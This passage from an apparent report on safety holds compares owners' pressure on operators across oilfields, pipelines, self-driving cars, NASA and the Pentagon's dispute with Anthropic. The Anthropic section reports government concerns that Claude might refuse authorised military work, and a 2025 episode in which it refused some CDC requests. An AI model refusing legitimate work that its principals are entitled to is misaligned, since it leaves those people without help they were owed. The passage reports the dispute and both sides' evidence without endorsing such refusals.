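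That shorter deadline could matter in a dispute over a hold. The form requires the operator to act prudently and follow good oilfield practice, but also to work with "due diligence and dispatch". Impatient owners could argue that ten days of tests showed a lack of dispatch, and the operator could reply that the tests were prudent. A test plan written before the dispute would help whoever has to settle it.

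Other agreements require no cause for removing an operator. In *Taqa Bratani v RockRose* (2020), the English High Court considered an agreement for the Brae oilfields in the North Sea that let the other owners vote to discharge the operator. RockRose, which had bought the operating company, argued that the owners had to use this power in good faith. The judge held that the power was unqualified. Although the dispute did not concern a safety hold, owners with a similar contract could remove an operator for being cautious without giving a reason.

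### The Trans-Alaska pipeline

Alyeska Pipeline Service Company runs the 800-mile pipeline that carries oil from Alaska's North Slope to the port of Valdez. In 2010 BP owned about 47% of it, ConocoPhillips 28% and ExxonMobil 20%, with smaller shares held by Koch and Chevron. A committee of the owners approved Alyeska's budget, and its president at the time had come from BP. Because these companies owned Alyeska, they could change its executives or spending without threatening to hire another firm.

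In 2004 the pipeline's owners approved a plan to replace old pumps with electric ones and automate the pump stations, so that fewer people would need to work there. The project ran years late and cost more than twice its original estimate of about $250 million. In 2015 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ruled that the owners had been imprudent to go ahead, largely because they had committed to the project before the engineering was far enough advanced. The commission was deciding which costs the owners could pass on to the pipeline's users, and it did not find that automation had made the pipeline unsafe.

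On 25 May 2010, Pump Station 9, the first station to switch to the new equipment, lost power while workers were testing its fire-control system during a planned shutdown. Backup power also failed. Relief valves opened, as designed for a loss of power, and oil flowed into a storage tank until it overflowed. The containment area around the tank held the thousands of barrels that spilled, and nobody was hurt.

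That year, employees and members of Congress also complained that budget limits and a plan to move technical staff to Anchorage were weakening maintenance, which Alyeska disputed. The public record shows that the owners wanted lower running costs and approved an automation project too early, and that a spill occurred at an automated station. Cost pressure may have contributed to the spill, but the case is not evidence of an ultimatum, because the record does not show an owner refusing money for the backup power that failed or threatening Alyeska for holding a repair.

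### BP's partners in the Macondo well

The Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig. BP operated the well and owned 65% of it. Anadarko owned 25%, and MOEX, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Mitsui, owned 10%. By that day the well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget, according to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster (2011).

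Despite these numbers, the commission's account mentions no anger from BP's partners. Earlier that month BP had stopped drilling about 1,800 feet short of the planned depth, telling its partners that the safety and integrity of the well required it. The commission describes no objection from either of them. It did find that many risky decisions by BP and its contractors had saved time and money, but it traced those decisions to the companies doing the work.

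The partners appear to have been passive. They could follow data from the well but had no part in running the rig. In 2011 a federal judge dismissed negligence claims against them, reasoning that access to the data did not oblige them to intervene. The ruling gives non-operators some reason to stay out of safety decisions, because a partner who gives instructions may become responsible for the result.

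BP's partners still paid heavily for staying passive. Anadarko publicly called BP's conduct reckless two months after the blowout, and in 2011 it paid BP $4 billion to settle their dispute over the costs. MOEX paid about $1.1 billion. If the partners had asked for the results of critical tests before the well's final stages, they would have risked a few days' delay.

Neither Alyeska nor Macondo is an example of owners telling an operator to release or be replaced. Such ultimatums may be rare, since owners who set the budget seldom need them. They may also be hard to find, because owners can make threats by telephone, disputes under these agreements often go to private arbitration, and an operator that gives in without an accident has no reason to publicize it.

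### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to change its terms or face exclusion. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

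Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the weapons limit by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He argued that mass surveillance also raised a reliability problem, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. The weapons limit is therefore closer to an engineering hold than the surveillance limit, which is partly a judgement about policy.

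On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's capabilities, but said that the department had many other vendors and that none would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

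Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

The government's case has two main parts. Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, rather than an unelected technology executive. The department had asked only for lawful uses, so on this view Congress and the courts should set any further limits. The department also operates the military systems that contain Claude and answers for them, while Anthropic is a supplier, and an operator has good reason to object if a supplier can restrict what a component does.

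The other part concerned operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time for an exception to a limit. That would be a poor arrangement in combat. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The government's lawyers pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

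Anthropic had answers to these points. It produced unrebutted evidence that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it. The disease-control agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the government to resolve the problem. Amodei had told the department that he did not object to the operation, and had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

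On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She accepted that the department could choose its own supplier, but found that the wider sanctions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. One designation relied on a law about sabotage by an adversary, and she found no reasonable basis for expecting sabotage. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

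The government won a separate case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Anthropic under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that its motives did not matter. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority accepted that a model's refusal during active operations could cost lives, and that the law did not require malice. The dissenting judge thought that the law did require malice.

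The two sides drew opposite conclusions from Claude's unreliability. Anthropic considered the model too unreliable to be trusted with lethal decisions. Katsas treated its unpredictability as a reason for the government to distrust it at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic knows its models well, but its claim would carry more weight with published test results that outsiders could check.

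The exclusion still covers the department's own work, including work by its contractors, but the appeals ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

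### Contract terms that blunt a threat

An operator has the best chance of protecting a future safety hold when it negotiates the contract, before an outage starts costing the owners money. Little direct evidence shows that particular clauses prevent accidents, so the case for them depends mostly on the incentives they create. Each clause also has drawbacks for the owners, and they are more likely to agree if the operator admits this.

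The contract can list the conditions that trigger a hold. For the power link, it might require one whenever a change to the control software, whether written by a person or an AI system, has not passed an agreed set of tests on a replica. Engineers could then point to a rule the owners had signed instead of having to justify caution from scratch in the middle of the night. The owners would lose revenue during some holds that later proved unnecessary, and they could no longer choose to take a chance when the link was earning most. No list can cover every fault, so the operator also needs a general power to hold for a new hazard, but must explain the decision in writing within a day or so.

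The contract can also protect the operator from financial penalties for a hold. The owners would keep paying its basic fee and exclude the held hours from any uptime target. Boeing's contract with Southwest had a clause with the opposite effect, under which a safety finding by the regulator would have cost Boeing money. Without that clause, Southwest would have had to pay for training itself. The power link's owners would similarly pay for an idle link, and they would have to guard against an operator that labels ordinary delays as safety work. They could limit the protection to ten days unless someone independent confirms that more time is needed.

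Both sides could choose an independent engineer in advance to settle disputes over a hold. British construction law gives an adjudicator 28 days to decide a dispute, but a ten-day hold would be over by then. The contract could instead set a limit of 48 hours and keep the hold in place until the engineer decides. The engineer should judge only whether the evidence meets the agreed conditions, without considering lost revenue.

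The owners would have to pay a share of the engineer's retainer, give the engineer regular access to the system, and accept decisions they dislike. The engineer's independence also needs protection. Barkett and colleagues point out that Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA nominally oversaw. If the link's owners could dismiss the engineer on their own, they could use the same threat again, so a fixed term that neither side can end without the other's agreement would be safer.

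Finally, the contract can allow removal only for cause, and state that a hold made in good faith is not a cause. The owners could still remove an operator for fraud, insolvency or repeated failure to meet the agreed standards. But they could be stuck with a firm that is merely slow or expensive, and a firm that is hard to dismiss has less reason to keep its prices down. A shorter contract would reduce this problem, but it would bring the next renewal closer, and owners can punish a hold by declining to renew. One compromise is to let owners end the contract without cause, but only with a year's notice and a payment that covers the operator's costs of leaving. They could still replace a cautious operator, but threatening to do so would be of little use during an outage.

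## Checking whether the organisation can resist pressure

An operator's contractual right to hold a release is of little use if nobody inside the firm will exercise it. At the power-link firm, an engineer has to voice a doubt, and the doubt has to reach someone who can stop the restart without losing their job. The owners, a regulator or the firm's board can check much of this from ordinary records before the next outage.

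### How a broken rule becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster. It means that people come to treat a departure from a safety rule as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Vaughan found that NASA and its contractors repeated the same sequence for years. Engineers noticed a warning sign, recorded it as a risk, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each safe flight then served as evidence in the next review.

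The power-link firm could drift in the same way. Suppose its rules require a replica test before any software change. One winter the replica is busy and a small change is urgent, so the chief engineer signs a waiver, and the change works. The next waiver cites the first. After six waivers, staff think only large changes need the test. A manager with the proper authority signed every waiver, and new engineers learn the looser practice as normal.

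Barkett and colleagues, who apply Vaughan's work to AI developers, contrast this process with the "amoral calculator" theory, in which managers knowingly trade safety for profit. In Vaughan's account, managers sincerely believe the system is safe, so asking whether they are honest won't reveal the problem. The paper draws four mechanisms from her work and later research, each of which leaves traces an outsider can look for.

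Production pressure can reverse the burden of proof. The consequences of delay are easy to see, so managers begin to ask for reasons to wait instead of reasons to go ahead. Engineers then have to show that a change is dangerous, which they often can't do without the tests they want time to run. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 found that engineers had been in this position. Foam had struck the wing during launch, and managers wouldn't request pictures of the wing without proof that they were needed, which the pictures themselves might have provided. The minutes of a release meeting may show this reversal if the chair asked whether anyone could prove harm and nobody had to present evidence of safety.

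An organisation can also mistake a run of past successes for proof of safety. If each release has a 1% chance of causing a serious failure, 20 releases in a row will still avoid one about 82% of the time. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers make this mistake when they treat a trouble-free launch as confirming both the model and the tests it passed. A sign of this mistake is a release document that relies on the system's record and contains little about the change itself.

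Vaughan called the third mechanism *structural secrecy*. Specialists know only their own part of the work, and each layer of management summarises for the one above, so a serious doubt can disappear without anyone hiding it. Barkett and colleagues write that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, had got used to handling small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them. Fear makes this worse. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School said that people keep quiet about safety because of oppressive hierarchies, or because they might look incompetent or negative. A reviewer can check for structural secrecy by comparing an engineer's original note with the version the board received.

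Inspectors can lose their independence when the organisation they inspect becomes their source of staff, money or information, as happened with the FAA and Boeing. AI developers mostly write, run and enforce their own safety policies, and Barkett and colleagues add that the expertise needed to check those policies builds up inside the same companies. A reviewer can ask who pays the inspector and when the inspector last refused something.

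Barkett and colleagues concede that they cannot prove AI developers are drifting. Safety researchers have left and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but companies that were learning from experience might look the same. They suggest checking whether the revisions follow new safety findings, which would point to learning, or a rival's launch, which would point to normalisation. The power-link firm could likewise check whether its waivers cluster after good test results or during weeks when electricity prices are high.

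### Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. It concludes that the probable cause was that the operator in the driver's seat was not watching the road because she was streaming a television show on her phone. It also cites Uber's inadequate safety culture, and much of the evidence concerns layers of protection that Uber had removed.

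The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicyclist, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path. It identified the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if braking could reduce the impact but not prevent it. Uber relied on the operator to intervene.

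The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo said it was switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. The companies had solved both problems by the time Uber resumed testing that December.

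About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one. The second operator had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber reasoned that with a new tablet, the driver could do this alone. Other developers, such as Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that the change gave the driver more to do and removed someone who might have noticed the danger or the driver's phone use.

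Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management, so the same person had to keep the cars running and judge whether they should run. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they checked, usually after someone had reported a problem, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use in less than a year.

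Three of the mechanisms help to explain this. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the company dropped the second operator partly because everything was going so well. Uber also failed to pass on knowledge within the company. Its instructors trained operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators met them routinely, yet the software could not assign a pedestrian that intention. Arizona required no application to test with an operator aboard, so there was little independent oversight to lose. The findings record no dispute in which an engineer had to prove that one operator was unsafe, so the case is not evidence of a reversed burden of proof.

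There is little evidence about commercial goals. Uber told investigators that using one operator per car let it put more test cars on the road. That reflects a demand for output, but more cars also gave the engineers more data. None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions commercial pressure or establishes who wanted the larger fleet or by when.

### Cruise's driverless taxi

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her. Cruise said in a statement that the car misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

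The boards of Cruise and its parent company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise then told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with a California regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October, including some who gave the briefings. The presenters planned to play a video of the whole accident and answer questions, and did not mention the dragging themselves. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly.

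Luu, who published detailed notes on the report, writes that the safety and engineering teams asked that afternoon whether Cruise should ground its fleet. The chief executive and chief operating officer said no. About two hours later, Cruise sent its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging. A paralegal filed another report nine days after the accident and also left out the dragging, because nobody had said to add it.

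The internal warning worked fairly well at first. An engineer spotted the taxi's second movement at 3:45 a.m., and senior leaders were discussing it by 6. But the information later failed to get from Cruise to the regulators. Barkett and colleagues worry about regulators who grow too friendly with a company, but the law firm found an "us versus them" attitude at Cruise. A regulator that keeps its distance may still depend on the company to tell it what happened.

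California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It accused Cruise of showing only part of the video, and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The law firm concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full version, although it could not determine which video the department saw and did not interview any regulators. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. Later that year Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports, and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false one.

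Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, weak coordination, hostility towards regulators and a misunderstanding of Cruise's duty to be open with them. It also found that executives were "fixated" on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise's car for the first collision. Protecting the company's reputation has commercial value, but Quinn Emanuel did not list a sales target, launch date or demand from General Motors among the causes.

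That omission should offer little reassurance. The firm's clients included General Motors' holding companies, and its instructions excluded the safety of Cruise's cars and operations. Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that General Motors hoped admitting poor leadership would help get the cars back on the road. An investigator would have needed a wider brief and a client independent of General Motors to look for pressure from the owner.

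### How well the signs predict accidents

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the disasters they chose, like the ones Rasmussen studied, cannot show how often drift ends badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found the same patterns in every industry. That supports the theory but also suggests many organisations show the signs without ever having a disaster.

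Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of operators will have a major accident in the next ten years, and that 90% of those operators reverse the burden of proof beforehand, as do 40% of the others. An operator that reverses the burden of proof then has about a 2.2% chance of a major accident, compared with about 0.17% for one that doesn't. Its risk is about 13 times higher, but about 98 out of 100 such operators will not have a major accident in that period.

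A reviewer who finds a reversed burden of proof has good reason to examine the next release closely, but not enough evidence to predict an accident, because nobody has measured how often accidents follow.

### Organisations that are both busy and safe

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work at high speed with very few serious accidents, which became known as *high-reliability organisations*. They observed air traffic control, aircraft carriers and an electricity company. Their work suggests that pressure for output need not eventually defeat caution.

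The researchers found that during busy periods on a carrier, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Crews trained constantly, and several people watched each critical step. Karl Weick and his colleagues retell the story of a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, his commanders publicly commended him.

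A power-link operator could copy that response to bad news, but some of the carrier's other advantages are harder to copy. The Navy does not report quarterly earnings, and it has no customers who could switch to a cheaper supplier overnight. Carriers also repeat much the same operations every day, while an AI-made fix may be unlike any change the engineers have seen. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so their evidence has a selection problem, as do the disaster studies, which chose organisations that had failed.

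A good safety record can also mislead. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the history of American nuclear weapons for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). There had been no accidental nuclear detonation, but he found a series of dangerous near misses that institutions had often played down.

### NASA's separate technical authority

A common remedy is to give safety decisions to engineers who are not responsible for the schedule. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends senior safety posts and rewards for habitual critics, and Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to make decisions that managers under pressure to ship cannot override. NASA tried a version of this after the *Columbia* board made it a central recommendation in 2003.

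The board found that the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work meant to check it. The board called for an independent authority to set technical standards, decide what counted as an abnormal event and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority would be able to grant waivers. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would not be responsible for cost or schedule. A programme manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would then need agreement from someone who gained nothing from an early launch.

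The board's models included the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines can keep water out and recover if it gets in. The Navy created it after losing the *Thresher* in 1963 and has not lost a certified submarine since. Better designs and shipbuilding probably also contributed to that record.

In 2005 NASA gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who delegated parts of it to senior specialists. The following year it reorganised the system around the engineering departments of its field centres, an arrangement less separate than the board had proposed.

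The arrangement had a hard test in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching *Discovery* because foam might come loose from parts of the fuel tank that engineers had not yet redesigned. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway, arguing in part that a long delay would create worse schedule pressure before the shuttles retired. Scolese and O'Connor did not contest the decision further, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* flew in July and returned safely.

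The separate authority made the objection formal and left the head of the agency to defend his decision in public, but it did not prevent the override. The objectors also kept their standing. Scolese became NASA's third-ranking official the next year, and O'Connor remained head of safety until 2011. Managers sometimes chose caution, as in early 2009, when they delayed another launch by about a month while engineers studied a broken fuel valve.

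NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after *Columbia* without losing another crew. It had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three. NASA also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so the record cannot show how much the technical authority achieved. The case for the authority rests mainly on its effect on individual decisions.

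### Questions with answers that can be checked

A reviewer learns more from questions whose answers can be checked against records than from asking whether safety comes first or whether anyone can speak up, because most companies will say yes to both.

| Question | Evidence to request | Reason for concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop a release? | A signed document that names the person, a deputy, and anyone who can reverse their decision | Many people may object, but only the manager responsible for revenue can decide |
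| To whom do they report? | The organisation chart, and the name of whoever sets their pay and budget | The same manager has promised the restart date |
| When did they last stop one? | Dated records of recent holds, with the test results that ended them | There have been hundreds of changes and no holds, or holds ended before the tests did |
| What happened to them? | Their later jobs, pay and duties, and a private conversation with them | They left or lost responsibilities soon afterwards |
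| Who had to prove what? | Minutes of the last disputed release | Managers asked the objectors to prove harm |
| What did outsiders learn? | The engineer's first note, beside what the board and the regulator received | The doubt shrank or vanished on the way |

Before the crash, Uber's self-driving division would have done badly on the first two questions because its head of operations was also its safety manager. Afterwards, it created a separate safety department and let any employee with a safety concern ask for testing to stop. At Cruise, staff could ask to ground the fleet, but the executives who ran the business made the decision. Asking the last question there would have exposed the missing information.

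Some worrying answers have innocent explanations. A firm that makes three simple changes a year may never have needed a hold, and an engineer who left after stopping a release may have wanted to move closer to family. Several such departures would be harder to explain that way. A small operator may not be able to afford a separate safety department, but it can have an engineer outside the project approve releases and have the board set that engineer's pay.

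If the power-link firm has never held back a change, its records can't show what happens to someone who does. The board could run an exercise in which an engineer raises an invented but realistic doubt about a planned release, without telling the managers beforehand. An observer would record how long the doubt takes to reach someone who can stop the release, how much of it is lost along the way, and what that person asks the engineer to prove.

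## Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of failure

An engineer who can stop a release still needs to know when to do so. Each day of testing costs money and may create new dangers, so a long hold can do more harm than the fault it guards against. Engineers and owners can use a short formula to compare the losses from waiting with the losses from failure, and to calculate how large a replacement threat must be to change the decision.

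### Deriving the rule

Suppose the operator releases the fix at once. Let p₀ be the chance that it fails in service, and L the loss if it does. Over many such decisions, the average loss is p₀L per release.

If the operator holds the fix for T days of testing, it pays c for each day. Waiting may also cause harm, such as a power shortage while the link is idle. Let q be the chance of that harm over the whole hold, and H its size. Testing lowers the chance that the fix fails from p₀ to p₁, but not to zero. Holding therefore costs cT + qH + p₁L, and is the cheaper choice when this is less than p₀L. Subtracting p₁L from both sides gives the rule:

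hold if (p₀ − p₁)L > cT + qH

The left side is the loss that testing should prevent, and the right side is the expected cost of waiting.

The numbers in this power link example are invented. The untested fix has a 4% chance of failing, and testing would cut that to 0.5%. A failed restart and a shortage could each cause a blackout, so L and H are both $1 billion. The idle link costs $2 million a day, the tests take ten days, and each day of waiting has a 0.05% chance of causing harm, or about 0.5% over the ten days. Testing therefore cuts the expected loss from failure by 3.5% of $1 billion, or $35 million. Waiting costs $20 million in revenue and $5 million in expected harm. The operator should wait for the tests, because they save $10 million more than the delay costs.

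That result covers all ten days together, but some of them may not be worth the cost. Each day of waiting costs about $2.5 million, so it has to reduce the chance of failure by at least a quarter of a percentage point to be worthwhile. How quickly the chance falls depends on the tests. If the first five days took it from 4% to 1% and the last five only from 1% to 0.5%, the last five would cost $12.5 million and reduce the expected loss by only $5 million, so the engineers should ask for five days.

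The rule also assumes that testing ends on time. If the engineers find a fault, repairing it may take another ten days and cost another $25 million. Waiting is still worth the money as long as the chance of needing those extra days is below 40%.

### How the same numbers can favour release

The calculation so far counted every loss, whoever suffers it, but an operator may bear only some of them. Suppose it pays the full $20 million for the idle link but only 40% of L and H, and the rest falls on insurers, the two grids and the public. Testing now saves it $14 million and waiting costs it $22 million, so releasing is better for the operator but worse for everyone taken together. With these figures, an operator has to bear at least two thirds of the possible losses before holding is in its own interest. A company worth $400 million can't pay for a $1 billion disaster, so it may have the same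 incentive to release even without insurance.

A contract can also correct this by lowering the operator's cost of waiting. If the owners keep paying the operator during a hold, its daily cost might fall to almost nothing. It would then compare a $14 million cost of failure with a $2 million cost of waiting, and choose to hold.

A replacement threat has a similar effect on an operator that bears every loss. Suppose the contract is worth $300 million to the operator, which thinks that holding brings a 10% chance of losing it. The threat adds $30 million to the expected cost of waiting, raising it to $55 million. Releasing has an expected cost of $35 million, so the operator releases. Holding was only $10 million better without the threat, so any chance of losing the contract above 3.3% is enough to change the decision. Even a casual remark by the owners that other firms are available could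 persuade the operator's board that the chance is that high.

The operator should also consider that it might lose the contract if a restart fails. If it certainly would, testing protects the contract as well as the grid, and the saving rises to $45.5 million. That is still less than $55 million, but the tipping point moves from 3.3% to about 6.8%. A termination payment would help more. If the owners had to pay $250 million for ending the contract without cause, the operator would stand to lose only $50 million. A 10% threat would then add $5 million, and holding would again be the better choice.

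A regulator comparing these costs should leave out the operator's loss of its contract. If the owners dismiss the operator, another firm gains most of what the operator loses, whereas no one makes a comparable gain from a blackout. The operator's directors can't ignore the loss of the contract so easily, so a sensible board and a sensible regulator can disagree even when they use the same estimates.

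Releasing early is sometimes best for everyone. Suppose a cold spell leaves both grids so short of power that each day without the link has a 1% chance of causing the $1 billion harm. Over ten days the chance is about 9.6%, and waiting costs roughly $116 million in all, against the $35 million that testing saves. The operator that bears 40% of the losses and the one that bears them all should both release, with or without a threat. Engineers who insisted on the full ten days would increase the danger. They might still justify one day of their most revealing tests if it cut the chance of failure by more than 1.2 percentage points.

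### Security flaws that attackers can already use

The cold spell is invented, but operators face much the same choice when a running system has a security flaw. The system usually keeps working while engineers test the repair, so the daily cost of waiting may be close to zero, but somebody could attack before the repair is installed. With no daily cost and the other power-link figures unchanged, ten days of testing would be worthwhile only if the chance of a $1 billion attack in that time were below 3.5%, or about 0.36% a day.

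Researchers are finding such flaws much faster than before. The standard public catalogue gives each one a number, called a CVE. On 13 November the 2026 count passed 100,000, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck cited in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that Microsoft's monthly release that week fixed nearly 1,100 flaws, up from an average of around 100 a month the year before. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI. The catalogue doesn't record how each flaw was found, so it can't be used to check this. For the first half of the year, VulnCheck could count only 1,061 flaws whose finders credited AI assistance, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026).

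Attackers are also moving faster. VulnCheck found that, among flaws attackers used, the median time from publication to first use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Some attacks come far sooner. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) describes flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller, one of which gives an attacker complete control without a password. A VulnCheck decoy recorded the first attempt to exploit them 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the American database.

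A published patch can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Google's researchers think attackers may now be automating this with AI, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched also offers less protection than before. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to computers remotely, have seen several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and another researcher then found it independently. An attacker could presumably find such a flaw independently too.

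Even so, attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck added 1,363 to its list of exploited flaws in 2026, and Clubic reports that attackers exploit a stable share of about 1.4%. CISA, the American cyber-security agency, had confirmed 283 exploited flaws by the time of NDTV's report, up from 245 in all of 2025. These counts will probably rise, because evidence of an attack often surfaces months later and a stable share of a much larger total means more exploited flaws. But they don't justify rushing every patch into a safety-critical system. Operators need to identify the small minority of flaws that are too dangerous to leave open for ten days.

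CISA's new deadlines are an attempt to do that. CISA (2026) issued a directive on 10 June that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer low-risk ones. Staff answer four questions:

- Can people outside the agency reach the system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers already use?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would a successful attacker gain total control, or only partial control?

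A flaw that meets at least three of these criteria has a three-day deadline, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Deadlines previously averaged two to three weeks. Other flaws now have deadlines of up to 60 days, and the least urgent repairs can wait for the system's next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. When CISA examined the flaws at one agency, about 1% needed attention within three days and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade.

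Agencies must follow the timetable from 7 December 2026. It doesn't bind private operators, though CISA encourages them to adopt it. A VulnCheck researcher said in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* that Britain and India had issued similar guidance. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. Results from 2025 support his doubt, as organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on that list and took a median of 43 days for a full fix.

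### Buying time with temporary protection

Agencies can sometimes meet a three-day deadline without installing an untested patch. They may instead disable the vulnerable system or take it off the internet, as Satter (2026) reports in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud companies serving the government, similarly lets those companies forgo a full repair once they have reduced a flaw's danger enough that attackers can no longer reach it from the internet or automate an attack.

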